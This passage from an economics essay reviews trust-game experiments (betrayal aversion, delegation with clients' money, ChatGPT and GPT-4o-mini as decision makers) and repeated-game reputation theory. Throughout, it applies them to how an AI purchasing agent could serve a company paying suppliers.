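| Chance | A passive second player | 0.32 |
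| The counterpart | The counterpart | 0.54 |

The first two figures are close, while the third is much higher. Bohnet and Zeckhauser conclude that people dislike being betrayed, apart from losing the money. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later used the same method in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States, and again found that people were generally less willing to take a risk when it came from another person.

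Going by the averages, the minimum probability of repayment that people require would rise from 0.32 to 0.54 if betrayal felt like losing roughly $3.50 on top of the $2 the truster actually loses. This extra felt loss makes people turn down profitable deals. When the probability of repayment is 0.5, trusting earns $11.50 on average, but someone who requires at least 0.54 keeps her $10.

Whether an agent should take the hurt of betrayal into account depends on what its principal will experience. An owner who deals with a supplier personally may be hurt when he cheats her, and that hurt is a real harm to her. If her agent makes hundreds of small payments and she sees only the monthly total, she probably won't feel betrayed by each supplier who falls short. An agent that was as cautious as the average participant would then give up profit to spare her a feeling she would not have. The agent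 should take betrayal into account only if she asks it to or would clearly be hurt.

Risk aversion is different, because a loss makes the principal poorer whether or not she knows who caused it. The agent should respect her attitude to risk, judged against her total wealth, but should not infer it from how readily she trusts others. Ashraf and colleagues found no significant link between trusting and choices among gambles, and other studies disagree on whether there is one.

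In *Disentangling trust from risk-taking*, Sonsino, Shifrin and Lahav (2017) compared how 110 MBA students trusted strangers with how they invested in lotteries. The students decided how much to entrust to a stranger in several games and, in most of them, estimated the chance of each possible return. They later decided how much to put into lotteries with the same returns and chances. They responded much less to the expected return when trusting strangers than when investing in lotteries, and trusting reduced their expected payoff by about 5%. An agent that copied how these students trusted would respond too little to the odds, judged by the students' own lottery choices.

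### A sense of duty

Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer argue in *Trust versus Rationality* that people often trust strangers because they feel they ought to. In their game, the truster can keep $5 or hand it over, in which case it becomes $20. The counterpart then either returns $10 or keeps everything. In the first of two studies, participants on average put the chance of repayment at 45% but wanted a 62% chance of winning before betting $5 on a lottery with the same payoffs. In the second, the figures were 59% and 75%. Judged by their own answers, about 30% of participants in each study should have trusted, but 64% did in the first and 56% in the second.

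Dunning and colleagues think people are reluctant to insult a counterpart by implying that he is dishonest. In one experiment, they removed the insult by making some counterparts toss a coin to decide whether to repay. Trust fell from 67% to 44%, even though the coin slightly improved the truster's odds of being repaid. Participants also said keeping the money was less rude when a coin would decide.

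This seems to contradict Bohnet and Zeckhauser, whose participants were *more* willing to rely on chance than on a person. The difference may come from what the researchers asked. People can name a minimum probability for a whole group of counterparts without insulting any of them, but when asked whether they will trust one particular person, they can't say no without rejecting him.

In one study, 41% of the people who trusted said they didn't want to or were ambivalent about it, while only 18% said they shouldn't or were ambivalent about whether they should. Their trust is therefore weak evidence of what they would want an agent to do. It is also weak evidence of a high α, because when Dunning and colleagues offered people a coin toss that would also pay a second person if they won, the extra benefit did not make them more willing to bet.

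The sense of duty made participants money. Counterparts repaid 79% of the time in the first study and 90% in the second, so handing over $5 earned an average profit of $2.90 and $4 respectively. But the duty helped only because participants underestimated how often counterparts would repay. An agent with good records would have known the true rates and trusted for that reason. Where counterparts rarely repay, a duty to trust would cost the principal money. An agent that declines a deal under a fixed rule also probably insults nobody, so the reason for the duty largely disappears. An agent should not adopt the duty unless the principal, on reflection, still wants to extend that courtesy at her own expense.

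### Learning the weight

The agent still has to find out how much its principal cares about the counterpart. She could tell it in writing, or it could infer the weight from her past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared these two methods for learning people's attitudes to risk. Participants chose only between lotteries that paid themselves, so the results do not show how well either method would recover α.

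The 267 American participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent. Later they chose from 13 new pairs. Ellis and Huang had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 predict each participant's new choices from her earlier ones, and another copy predict them from her written instructions. The predictions were right 74% of the time with the earlier choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no information about the participant. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions, provided those choices were not among the easiest.

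The participants' writing seems to have been the main problem. When Claude wrote instructions based on a participant's choices, an agent that followed them was right 73% of the time. But for 28% of participants, their own written instructions worked better than their choices. Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly better than guessing.

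A few well-chosen decisions might reveal α just as easily, since a rough estimate needs only one number. But records of past trust would not be enough, because the agent could not tell whether a principal who has often paid in advance expected 15 back and cared only about money, or expected 6 and had an α of 0.2. With a supplier known to return 6, the first principal would want the agent not to pay in advance, and the second would want it to.

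The agent would do better to offer her choices like those in the dictator game. It could ask whether she would take $4,000 less so that a supplier gets $24,000 more. If she says yes, her weight is at least 1/6. If she says no, it could ask about giving up $1,000 so that he gets $20,000, which tests for a weight of 1/20. These choices don't involve anyone's honesty, so they should not trigger a duty to trust. She might still give the answer that makes her look kind, especially if no money depends on it. Ellis and Huang say that the wish to look good could make stated preferences differ from revealed ones.

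When a principal's written instructions conflict with her earlier choices, the choice of model may decide which prevails. Ellis and Huang gave models both and looked at cases where the two led to different predictions. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. A principal who writes "be generous to suppliers" but always bargains hard should therefore tell her agent which to follow. The agent can help by showing her the total cost. She might give up $4,000 for a supplier's sake once, but not fifty times a year, which would cost her $200,000. Her answer after seeing that figure would be closer to her considered interests than either her written instruction or her past choices.

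### When the weight is unknown

Many principals will not mention the supplier's interests, and an agent should not take this silence as approval of its default behavior. A principal may say nothing about α because she assumes that the agent shares hers. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked people to make economic choices, including some that affected others, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Individuals also tended to expect the model to choose as they had.

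The agent could then assume a weight of 0, assume the population average, or ask. If it assumes 0, it will sometimes decline when a generous principal would want it to pay. If a supplier would return 6 and her weight is 0.2, declining leaves her 0.8 worse off by her own preferences. A principal who cares only about money would lose 4 if the agent paid the same supplier. Wrongly declining is the larger mistake only when the generous principal's weight exceeds 1/3. It is also easier to correct, since she still has the money and can give some of it to the supplier, though without the tripling.

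One argument for using the population average is that it can make principals better off on average. Suppose that half of all principals have a weight of 0 and half a weight of 0.4, so the average is 0.2. An agent that used the average would pay the supplier who returns 6. Each selfish principal would lose 4 and each generous one would gain 5.6 in her own terms, for an average gain of 0.8. But the selfish principals would be paying for a result that only the others want, and an agent that acts for one of them has no reason to accept this on her behalf. Whether a designer may accept it for all principals is a separate question. There is also no reliable average to use, because the experiments measured generosity towards strangers with an experimenter's money.

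Asking the principal is better than either assumption, but the agent needs to ask only when her answer could change its decision. If it expects to get back more than it sends, trust serves any principal whose weight is 0 or more. If the threshold is as high as 0.91, it can decline without asking. It should ask when it expects to get back less than it sends but a moderately generous principal might still want the deal. In the running example, it would ask whether she accepts an expected loss of $4,000 so that the supplier gains $24,000. If she doesn't answer in time, the agent should keep her money.

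## What changes when an agent stakes someone else's money

Even an agent that knows exactly what its principal wants cannot simply copy what she would do with her own money. In most of the experiments described so far, trusters risked their own money, and their counterparts knew it. When an agent risks its principal's money instead, counterparts may repay less because the agent that trusted them had nothing to lose. The agent may also send more or less than the principal would have.

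### What counterparts repay to a client

Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2012), in *Playing the Trust Game with Other People's Money*, tested both possibilities with 180 students in Norway. Half played the standard game in 45 pairs. Each player started with 100 kroner (about 14 euros), and the counterpart received three times whatever the sender staked. In the other 45 pairs, each sender managed 100 kroner for a client, an anonymous student who was not in the room. The sender got a fixed fee of 100 kroner, and anything the counterpart returned went to the client. Both players knew this. The clients collected their money a few days later.

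The averages, in kroner, were:

| | Sender's own money | Client's money |
|---|---|---|
| Amount sent | 65.04 | 59.18 |
| Amount returned | 78.27 | 50.91 |
| Owner of the money ends with | 113.22 | 91.73 |
| Owner's gain | +13 | −8 |
| Counterpart's gain | 117 | 127 |
| Surplus | 130 | 118 |

The surplus was only 9% smaller when senders managed a client's money instead of their own. But the clients lost 8 kroner, while senders who risked their own money made a profit of 13. The clients' counterparts gained 126 kroner, which was the whole surplus of 118 plus the 8 that the clients lost.

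Lower returns explain nearly all of the difference between the two groups of owners. If counterparts had repaid clients at the same rate as senders, the smaller stakes would have cost the clients only about 1 krone. For each krone sent, counterparts returned 1.20 when the money was the sender's own and 0.86 when it was a client's. In the running example, a company that sent 10 would get back 12 at the first rate and 8.6 at the second. The counterparts' return share fell from 40% to 29%, below the break-even share of a third. For a risk-neutral principal who wants only money, the best decision therefore changed from sending everything to sending nothing.

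The gap between the two groups is better established than the clients' loss. A rank test on the final payoffs gives a p-value of 0.03 for the gap. But the clients' payoffs had a standard deviation of about 58 kroner, so the average over 45 clients has a standard error of about 8.6, slightly more than the loss of 8.3. The true average could easily be break-even. The senders' profit of 13 is uncertain for the same reason.

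The whole effect comes from female counterparts. Men returned 72 kroner on average to senders who had risked their own money and 76 to clients. Women returned 85 to the senders and only 40 to clients. Kvaløy and Luzuriaga connect this with earlier evidence that women respond more than men to the circumstances of an experiment. But only 14 men decided how much to return to a client, too few to conclude much about men. Kvaløy and Luzuriaga also cite many studies in which women repaid as much as men or more.

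The mix of men and women also affected the clients' loss. By chance, 31 of the 45 counterparts who repaid clients were women, compared with only 22 of the 45 who repaid senders. If both groups had included 22 women, and men and women had each returned the same average amounts as they did, clients would have got back about 58 kroner, only a krone less than their senders sent. Counterparts would still have repaid clients much less than they repaid senders, but the main result, that trusting with someone else's money loses money, would have nearly disappeared.

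The women's returns also responded less to the size of the stake when the money was a client's. In Kvaløy and Luzuriaga's regressions, each extra krone a woman received raised her return by about 0.50 kroner when the sender had risked her own money, and by about 0.23 when she had risked a client's. Because the stake was tripled, an extra krone sent would bring back about 1.5 kroner in the first case and 0.7 in the second. Both figures are somewhat too high because the regressions allow for negative returns, which no real counterpart could make. A client facing these counterparts would have wanted her sender to stop well before the stake reached 59.

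The published version, *Playing the trust game with other people's money* (Kvaløy and Luzuriaga, 2014), reports the same pattern. Senders staked similar amounts whether the money was their own or a client's, but clients got less back, and only senders who risked their own money made a profit. The results again differed between men and women.

### Why counterparts may repay a client less

Kvaløy and Luzuriaga explain the lower returns by arguing that counterparts have less kindness to repay. Sending money is kinder when the sender risks losing her own. A sender on a fixed fee gives up nothing, and the counterpart cannot reward her anyway, because the return goes to someone else.

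This explanation holds only if gratitude motivates repayment, which is uncertain because two later studies did not reproduce Cox's evidence for it.

The design also allows other explanations, because several things changed at once. The sender risked nothing, she could not benefit from the return, and the person who did benefit was a stranger outside the room who had made no decisions. A counterpart may care less about someone absent. He may also have felt that the sender's side had already done well, since she was guaranteed her 100 kroner.

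A company that lets an AI system pay suppliers is in a different position from these clients. The company decides to use the agent, sets its limits and bears the loss if a supplier cheats. A supplier could reasonably see the company as the one who trusted him, and repay it for that. Kvaløy and Luzuriaga similarly suggest that a counterpart could reward the agent by repaying the principal if he believed that the two wanted the same thing. They did not test this. One way to do so would be to give the sender a share of the client's result.

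### When an AI makes the decision

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. In its online experiment, 2,905 people played five games, including a trust game with a single stake. Each player had 5 units. The truster could send 2, which became 6, and the counterpart could return any part of the 6. ChatGPT decided for some trusters, either by random assignment or because they had chosen to delegate. These trusters still received the resulting payoff, so they gained or lost by ChatGPT's decision.

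Counterparts returned an average of 2.55 units when a person had decided to trust them and 2.35 when ChatGPT had. The share they returned fell from 42.5% to 39%. At those rates, a stake of 10 units would bring back 12.75 if a person made the decision and 11.75 if ChatGPT did, so the principal would still profit, but by 1.75 units instead of 2.75. This drop is much smaller than the one in Norway and comes from a far larger sample.

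The experimental method may have exaggerated even this drop. Each participant stated one return for a human decision and another for a decision by ChatGPT, and seeing the two cases side by side may make people feel they should treat them differently. In another treatment, participants knew that the other player might have delegated but not whether she had, and they treated her much like a human player. Someone who wanted higher returns could therefore try to conceal the agent, though identity checks like those in *Binding Agent ID* would make that difficult.

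Players were generally as prosocial when the other player had chosen to delegate to ChatGPT as when a random draw had imposed it on her. So people seem neither to punish a principal for choosing to use an agent nor to give her credit for it. Players also treated ChatGPT no better when it was adapted to the person it acted for. For this version, some participants answered seven short questions about their personality, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency, and ChatGPT was told to decide like a person with those preferences. On average, players doubted that it adequately represented the other person, so it remains unclear whether they would repay an agent they believed did.

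Dvorak and colleagues found little sign that reciprocity explained the weaker results with AI, but the index they used can hide an effect. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, explains that the index adds what counterparts return in the trust game to the lowest offer people accept in a different game. Returns to the AI fell while the lowest acceptable offer rose slightly, so the two changes partly cancelled out. Participants also said they cared less about equality when an AI decided for the other person, which could explain the lower returns at least as well as a lack of gratitude.

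People were also more reluctant to trust an AI than to repay one. 74% of participants sent their 2 units when a person would decide on the return, compared with 62% when ChatGPT would decide. The earlier version estimates that lower trust and lower returns together reduced payoffs by 3.5% in each role. That percentage is small because the payoffs include the 5 units that each player started with and mostly never risked. If we leave those units out, the truster's expected gain falls from about 0.4 units to about 0.2.

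The two experiments suggest a range for an agent that has no better evidence. Counterparts returned about 8% less to a principal when ChatGPT decided for her, and about 28% less per krone to a client whose sender was on a fixed fee. Applying these reductions to the average share of 0.372 from Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis gives about 0.34 and 0.27. A company that sent 10 would then get back between 8 and 10.3, a gain of at most about 0.3, whereas a person risking her own money would have gained 1.16. An agent that relied on the published averages for human trusters would therefore trust too readily when those averages imply a modest gain.

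### When an agent decides how much to return

The counterpart may also use an agent. In *Delegated Trust* (Fershtman, 2007), students at Tel Aviv University played trust games in which a third person, acting as the counterpart's agent, decided how much of the tripled stake to return. The truster started with 100 points and the counterpart with 20. The agent received 100 points however much he returned.

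Agents whom the instructions described simply as "agent" returned 56% of what they had received, compared with 25% for counterparts who decided for themselves. Trusters ended with 148.5 points when paired with these agents and 98 when paired with the other counterparts, although they had not sent the agents significantly more.

The comparison uses only 15 groups with such an agent and 10 pairs without one, and the counterparts in those pairs were unusually selfish compared with those in other experiments. The difference is smaller in a larger comparison. Across all five treatments with an agent (99 groups), counterparts returned about 45% on average, which is still more than counterparts usually return.

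In the other four treatments, Fershtman told everyone that the agent belonged to one of the two players, and in some of them that player paid the agent from his points. Agents who belonged to the counterpart returned 42% or 35%, depending on who paid them. They returned more of his money than the counterparts in the ten pairs returned of their own. Agents who belonged to the truster returned 43% or 51%, less than the neutral agents, though one would expect more. Fershtman concludes that the labels had no reliable effect. Telling an agent whose side he was on apparently did little to make him loyal when he had no stake in the result and no further instructions.

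A principal therefore has reason to ask who on the other side will decide the return. A supplier's salaried manager who can be fair at his employer's expense may deliver more than the owner would. But that generosity is disloyal to the supplier, who has a strong reason to prevent it with a bonus or a rule. This is even easier if the supplier's agent is an AI system, since the supplier writes its instructions.

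### How much agents send

In Norway, the second possible effect was hard to detect. Senders sent an average of 59 kroner of a client's money and 65 of their own, a difference that chance could easily produce. The experiment had too few senders to detect even a moderate change. The data are compatible with agents sending anywhere from 20 kroner less of a client's money than of their own to 8 kroner more.

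If the average returns are a fair guide, sending about the same amount was a mistake for the clients, because the returns had changed. The senders could not have known this, since they played one round and had no record to learn from. But an agent that asks what it would do with its own money can be expected to make this kind of mistake.

Kvaløy and Luzuriaga also review studies of people who take risks for others outside the trust game. Some found that people take less risk with someone else's money than with their own, and others found that they take more.

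*The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking* (Charness and Jackson, 2007) is one of the studies that found more caution. It used a *stag hunt*, a game in which two players choose at the same time between a safe and a risky option. The safe option pays 8 whatever the other player does. The risky option pays 9 if both choose it, but only 1 to a player who chooses it alone. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together.

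The game resembles a trust game because a player has to rely on the other to earn the larger amount. She risks 7 to gain 1, so the risky option earns more on average than the safe one only if the other player also chooses it with a probability above 7/8. But he has no temptation to betray her, because if he expects her to take the risk, he earns most by taking it too. He might still choose the safe option out of caution or by mistake.

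In six sessions at the University of California, Santa Barbara, 96 people played the game 15 times for themselves alone. Half of them also decided for a pair in 15 rounds, in which a silent, anonymous partner received the same payoff as the decider. Players chose the risky option 61% of the time when playing for themselves and 44% when playing for a pair.

Of the 48 people who decided in both conditions, 32 behaved essentially the same way in each. Fourteen took the risk clearly less often when they had a partner, and two took it more often.

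Charness and Jackson report that this caution reduced the two sides' combined earnings, which averaged 16.47 per round when people played for themselves and 15.81 when they played for pairs. But given how the other deciders behaved, playing safe was slightly better for a decider's partner. When people played for pairs, those who chose the risky option met another risk-taker only 85% of the time and earned an average of 7.8, less than the safe 8. When people played for themselves, risk-takers met one another 92% of the time and earned 8.4. Combined earnings fell because deciders on both sides were more cautious when they played for pairs.

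Charness and Jackson offer three possible reasons for the caution. The decider may want to avoid blame. She may think she likes risk more than most people do, and correct for this when her choice affects somebody else. Or she may have learned that responsible people are careful. Only the second reason would make her a better agent, since she would be trying to follow her partner's preferences instead of her own. But it fits the data poorly, because people who said they liked to gamble were no more likely to change their behaviour than those who did not.

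An AI agent may have good reason to send less, even with no taste for risk of its own to correct for, because it doesn't know how much its principal can afford to lose. In the earlier example of logarithmic utility, where one supplier in four returns nothing, a principal who owns 10 should send 2.5 and one who owns 40 should send all 10. If the agent sends only 2.5 for the richer principal, she misses a benefit worth about 0.4 to her. If it sends 10 for the poorer one, she has a one in four chance of losing everything she owns. An agent that can't tell which principal it has should send close to 2.5 until it finds out.

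That argument is about the principal's wealth. It gives the agent no reason to be more cautious than a well-informed principal would be. An agent that kept turning down profitable deals to avoid blame would cost the principal money.

### A language model playing for a pair

DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI’s Strategic Risk-Taking*, repeated the stag hunt with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in place of the human players. Two copies of the model played 15 rounds against each other, and each saw a summary of the earlier rounds. The prompts cast the model as a participant deciding for itself in 500 sessions and for a pair in another 500. The silent partners existed only in the prompt, so nobody gained or lost anything.

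When the model played for itself, it chose the risky option in 61% of its decisions, almost exactly the same rate as people. When it played for a pair, its rate rose to 76%, while the rate for people fell to 44%.

DeAngelo and colleagues then replaced the words "Stag" and "Hare" with "Option A" and "Option B", and left the payoffs as they were. The model now chose the risky option in 1% of decisions for itself and 3% for a pair. They also kept the original names but told the model what sort of person it was, in a few words such as "You are a man". Some of the results were:

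| Prompt | Risky choices for itself | Risky choices for a pair | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names, no persona | 61% | 76% | +15 |
| Neutral names, no persona | 1% | 3% | +2 |
| A man | 79% | 56% | −23 |
| A woman | 63% | 18% | −46 |
| A 75-year-old | 74% | 43% | −31 |
| An extroverted person | 100% | 88% | −12 |
| An introverted person | 13% | 4% | −9 |
| A competitive person | 18% | 89% | +71 |

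Under most personas, the model became more cautious when it played for a pair, as people do. Without a persona, or as a "competitive" person, it became less cautious, so the effect of responsibility on this model has no fixed direction. Changing two words in the names of the options mattered far more than whether the choice affected anyone else.

The close match with human behaviour at 61% looks like an accident of wording. Charness and Jackson's participants never saw the words "Stag" and "Hare". Their instructions described the choice as whether to add a link to a network. The version with neutral names is closer to what those people faced, and in that version the model took the risk 1% of the time. The familiar names may have led the model to repeat what it had read about a famous game, in which the stag is the cooperative and admirable choice.

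With neutral names, the difference between 1% and 3% is weak evidence. DeAngelo and colleagues treat each decision as a separate observation, which makes the difference look highly significant. But two copies of the model tended to settle on the same option and stay there for the rest of the session. The 139 risky choices for a pair could all have come from five sessions out of 150, and the 48 choices for itself from two. The difference between 61% and 76% is much more reliable, because it would be significant even if each of the 500 sessions counted as a single observation.

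Another test shows more directly how well the model served the player whose role it took. DeAngelo and colleagues paired it with a program that chose between the two options at random with equal probability. Against such an opponent, the risky option earns 5 on average and the safe one 8, so a player who wants money should never take the risk. The model took it 36% of the time when playing for itself and 38% when playing for a pair, so each person it played for, real or imaginary, lost about 1.1 units per round. It did take the risk much less often than it had against another copy of itself, but still far more often than it should have.

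These results come from one small model that is now several generations old, so they cannot show whether newer models take too much risk for other people, too little, or the right amount. They also do not show how a model behaves when it is told who its principal is, what her limits are, and that it should protect her money. They do give a principal reason to distrust results from a single wording, including reassuring ones. If the agent's instructions will describe a purchase of parts, a test with abstract options or a familiar textbook game may be a poor guide to what the agent will do with the company's 10.

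### Language models as trusters

In the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues, ChatGPT played the truster, and its decisions affected real people's pay. It often trusted, but when it played the counterpart, it returned little. The researchers used a version from early 2023, so its behaviour is now only of historical interest. They also didn't instruct it to look after the participant whose money it was staking. They told it to pretend to be a person and, in some treatments, gave it that person's preferences.

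Participants delegated this decision to ChatGPT 51% of the time when the other side would know and 55% when it would not, compared with only about a quarter of the time in the stag hunt. Some may have delegated to save effort, since those who decided for themselves had to write a short justification.

ChatGPT's readiness to trust left principals better off when the counterpart was human, because people returned 2.35 units on average for the 2 it sent. But this doesn't show that ChatGPT was pursuing the principal's gain. Sending the money also raised the total surplus by 4 units, so an agent pursuing either the principal's gain or total surplus would have sent it. Against a counterpart also run by ChatGPT that returned little, the same readiness to trust would have served the principal badly.

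Later work has looked at whether models adjust their trust to the situation. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* describes an earlier study in which advanced models played the trust game. Their behavior resembled human trust and responded to the risk and the prospect of repayment. The paper objects that such games capture only a narrow part of trust, since the model expresses trust through a few numbers within fixed payoffs.

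An agent's resemblance to people is weak evidence that it serves its principal. A model that had learned to send half the stake, or to ignore the counterpart's temptation to defect, would make the same mistakes with the principal's money.

The same paper describes research which found that language model agents in groups often treat whatever another agent tells them as credible, unless their instructions make them sceptical. An agent that estimates its return from the merchant's own description of his reliability could therefore be misled, even if it then applied the break-even rule correctly.

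Experimenters could use the trust game to test whether an agent serves its principal or maximises total surplus, by varying the expected return while keeping the surplus the same. Suppose an agent holds 10 for a company that is risk-neutral and wants only money, and any stake it sends will triple. The agent sees records showing that similar suppliers returned an average of 40% of the tripled stake in one version and 30% in the other, whatever the size of the stake. An agent that serves the company sends 10 in the first version and nothing in the second. An agent that maximises the surplus sends 10 in both, and one that imitates people sends about 5 in both, perhaps a little less in the second.

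A third version could test whether the agent takes into account that suppliers may treat AI buyers differently. In the records, suppliers would return 40% to buyers who decided for themselves and 30% to buyers who used an AI system. The loyal choice is then to send nothing, even though the average across all the records might be above a third. Each version should be run with several wordings that change the product, the names and the company description but keep the payoffs the same. If the amount sent changes with the wording, as it did for GPT-4o-mini, the company cannot rely on the agent's judgement about trust and should set the stake itself.

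## How repeated dealings and reputation change the answer

A company that orders parts every month can stop ordering from a supplier who keeps an advance payment without delivering. A one-time buyer has no later orders to withhold. The threat works only if those later orders are worth more to the supplier than the advance.

Suppose the company's agent sends the whole endowment, E, in every round as long as the supplier returns an agreed amount, y. If he ever returns less, the agent never sends him anything again. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit in the next round, allowing for the chance that there is no next round. If that chance is the only reason for discounting, a δ of 0.8 means that each order has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so the relationship lasts five rounds on average.

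A supplier who keeps faith earns kE − y in every round, starting now. Today's value of those earnings is

(kE − y)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (kE − y)/(1 − δ).

A supplier who defaults does best to keep everything, because the agent will stop whether he falls short by a little or a lot. He gets kE once and nothing afterwards. He therefore keeps faith if

(kE − y)/(1 − δ) ≥ kE,

which simplifies to y ≤ δkE. The principal gains only if y is greater than E. Both conditions can hold only if δkE is greater than E, so profitable trust requires a δ above 1/k.

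In the running example, with a δ of 0.8, the supplier will return at most 24 out of 30. Any return from 10 to 24 can therefore last:

| Return each round (y) | Principal's gain per round | Supplier's gain per round | Value to supplier of keeping faith | Value to supplier of defaulting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 75 | 30 |
| 24 | 14 | 6 | 30 | 30 |
| 27 | 17 | 3 | 15 | 30 |

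The threat to stop is also credible. After a default, the supplier expects no further orders whatever he does, so he would keep any money the agent sent him. The agent's best choice for the company is then to send nothing.

Ordinary trade needs a much longer relationship than the laboratory game. If an advance of 10 lets the supplier deliver parts worth at most 11, δ has to exceed 0.91, which means more than eleven expected rounds. Even at a δ of 0.95, the supplier would return at most 10.45, so the company could gain at most 0.45 per round.

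### Who gets the surplus

Repetition can make trust profitable for a principal who cares only about her own money, but it doesn't determine how the two sides divide the surplus. The supplier might announce that he will return 10.5 and never more. If he means it, and the company has no other use for its money, a loyal agent should accept, because the company gains 0.5 per round instead of nothing, even though the supplier earns 19.5.

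The agent could also insist on 20 and threaten to leave. Which side gives way depends on their alternatives and on what each believes about the other. If a second supplier would return 14, the agent can refuse anything less from the first. An agent that wants more than a token gain for its principal therefore has to look for other suppliers, and may have to turn down a profitable offer to get a better one.

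An agent that maximised total surplus in each round could not credibly threaten to stop sending stakes. Each stake of 10 creates a surplus of 20 even if the supplier kept the last one, so the agent would keep sending them. A supplier who knew this would never repay, and the company would lose 50 over five rounds. Total surplus would still be 100, the same as with a loyal agent and a supplier who repays. The loyal agent gives the supplier a reason to share the gain because it is willing to stop, even though stopping reduces total surplus.

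### Last rounds, lost deliveries and new names

If both sides know which order is the last, the supplier has no reason to honor it. The agent foresees this and doesn't place it. But then the supplier has nothing to lose by defaulting on the order before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier order. In theory, a company that announces exactly twelve monthly orders has no more protection than a one-time buyer. An agent should avoid revealing that an order is the last, or secure that order by contract.

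Errors also weaken the threat. Schmidt (1994), in *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models*, gives the example of a creditor who doesn't receive a payment. The debtor may never have meant to pay, she may have forgotten, or the post may have lost her cheque. In Schmidt's model, where every action can go wrong, a creditor may give a dependable debtor a grace period but refuse one to a debtor with a bad record.

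A numerical example shows why some leniency benefits the company. Suppose the supplier sends parts worth 15 each time, one delivery in ten gets lost, and the agent can't tell loss from theft. The losses reduce the company's average gain from 5 to 3.5 per round. If the agent stops for good after the first missing delivery, the relationship lasts about 3.6 rounds on average instead of five, and the company's total gain is 12.5, compared with 25 if no deliveries were lost. If the agent never stopped, the company would gain 17.5 in total from an honest supplier, but the supplier would have no reason to stay honest. Stopping with a probability of one third after each missing delivery is enough to deter this supplier from cheating, and it raises the company's total gain from 12.5 to about 15.4.

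A supplier who can come back under a new name escapes the threat. If the agent sends 10 to any new name at once, the supplier can cheat in every round, which is worth 150 to him, twice the 75 he would earn by always returning 15. The agent can make new names wait for a full order. If the wait is one round, cheating every time is worth 83, still more than honesty. If it is two rounds, cheating is worth only 61, so the supplier does better to keep his name and repay.

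Honest newcomers also have to wait, and the company loses the profit it could have made with them. Identity checks like those in *Binding Agent ID* could shorten the wait by making it harder for a supplier to escape its record.

### Starting small

The agent can begin with a small order instead of making a new supplier wait. The economist Joel Watson has analysed relationships in which each side is unsure whether the other will cheat and the stakes start low and grow.

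Suppose only one new supplier in four will return half of what he receives for as long as the orders continue. The other three take the first advance and disappear. With a δ of 0.8, an agent that begins with an order of 10 loses 1.25 on average, because its losses on the suppliers who disappear exceed its profits from the one who stays. An agent that begins with 1 and moves to 10 after the first repayment gains about 4.4 on average. It loses only 1 on each supplier who disappears and gives up little profit by starting small with the one who stays.

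A more patient cheat would repay the first order to steal the second. If he returns 1.5 out of 3, he gives up 1.5 now for the chance to keep 30 in the next round, which is worthwhile even at a δ of 0.06. A single small test therefore exposes only suppliers who are incompetent or very impatient.

Raising the stakes gradually exposes more cheats. If each order is g times as large as the last, a supplier who intends to cheat does best to cheat on the first order when δg is below 1/2. That means suppliers with a δ below 0.25 if orders double each time, and those with a δ below 0.4 if orders grow by a quarter. But at the slower rate, orders need eleven increases to get from 1 to 10, so a company that expects five rounds would never reach a full order. How slowly to start therefore depends on how long the relationship is likely to last, as well as on how many cheats there are.

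### Reputation among one-time buyers

A supplier may deal with many buyers but only once with each. A buyer he mistreats cannot punish him, but later buyers can refuse to deal with him if they know how he treated earlier ones.

If everyone is certain that the long-lived player cares only about money, and everyone knows who the last buyer is, the argument from the last round rules out trust here too. David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little uncertainty can restore trust. As Schmidt explains, if buyers think the long-lived player might prefer to honor their trust, even a player without that preference has a reason to act as if he had it, at least until the end is near.

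The running example shows how little uncertainty is enough. A supplier meets eight buyers in turn. Each buyer has 10 to send, and the supplier can return 15 or nothing. Let μ be the probability that he is the kind who always repays. The last buyer trusts him only if she puts that probability at 2/3 or more, since only then does she expect to get back at least the 10 she sends.

When μ is below 2/3, a selfish supplier in equilibrium repays the seventh buyer just often enough that repayment raises the last buyer's belief that he is honest to exactly 2/3. If he always repaid, the last buyer would learn nothing from repayment and would refuse, so he would have repaid for no benefit. If he never repaid, a single repayment would prove him honest, so he would want to make it. By Bayes' rule, the seventh buyer's total chance of repayment in equilibrium is μ divided by 2/3, which reaches the 2/3 she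 needs when μ is 4/9, or (2/3)².

Each buyer's threshold is 2/3 of the next buyer's. For the first of eight buyers it is (2/3)⁸, or about 0.04, so she is willing to trust the supplier even if there is only a 4% chance that he is honest.

The benefits go mainly to the early buyers. If μ is 0.17, even a selfish supplier always repays the first three, and each gains 5. The fourth gains about 3 on average. After that, a selfish supplier cheats just often enough for trusting buyers to break even, so an agent acting for the seventh buyer gains nothing on average by trusting a supplier with an unbroken record.

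Drew Fudenberg and David Levine later proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of short-lived ones. Under certain conditions, if the long-lived player is patient enough, he can earn nearly as much as if he could publicly commit to whatever conduct suited him best. In the trust game, a supplier would like to commit to returning just over 10, which is just enough to attract a buyer who wants only money, and would then keep almost the whole surplus of 20. One condition is that buyers can see how the supplier behaves, which they can't do if nobody trusts him.

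Camerer and Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, tested the Kreps–Wilson theory with a lending game. One borrower faced eight lenders in turn. Each lender chose whether to lend, and the borrower then chose whether to repay any loan he received. The borrower usually earned more by defaulting, but the lenders knew the small probability that the experimenters had set his payoffs so that he would prefer to repay.

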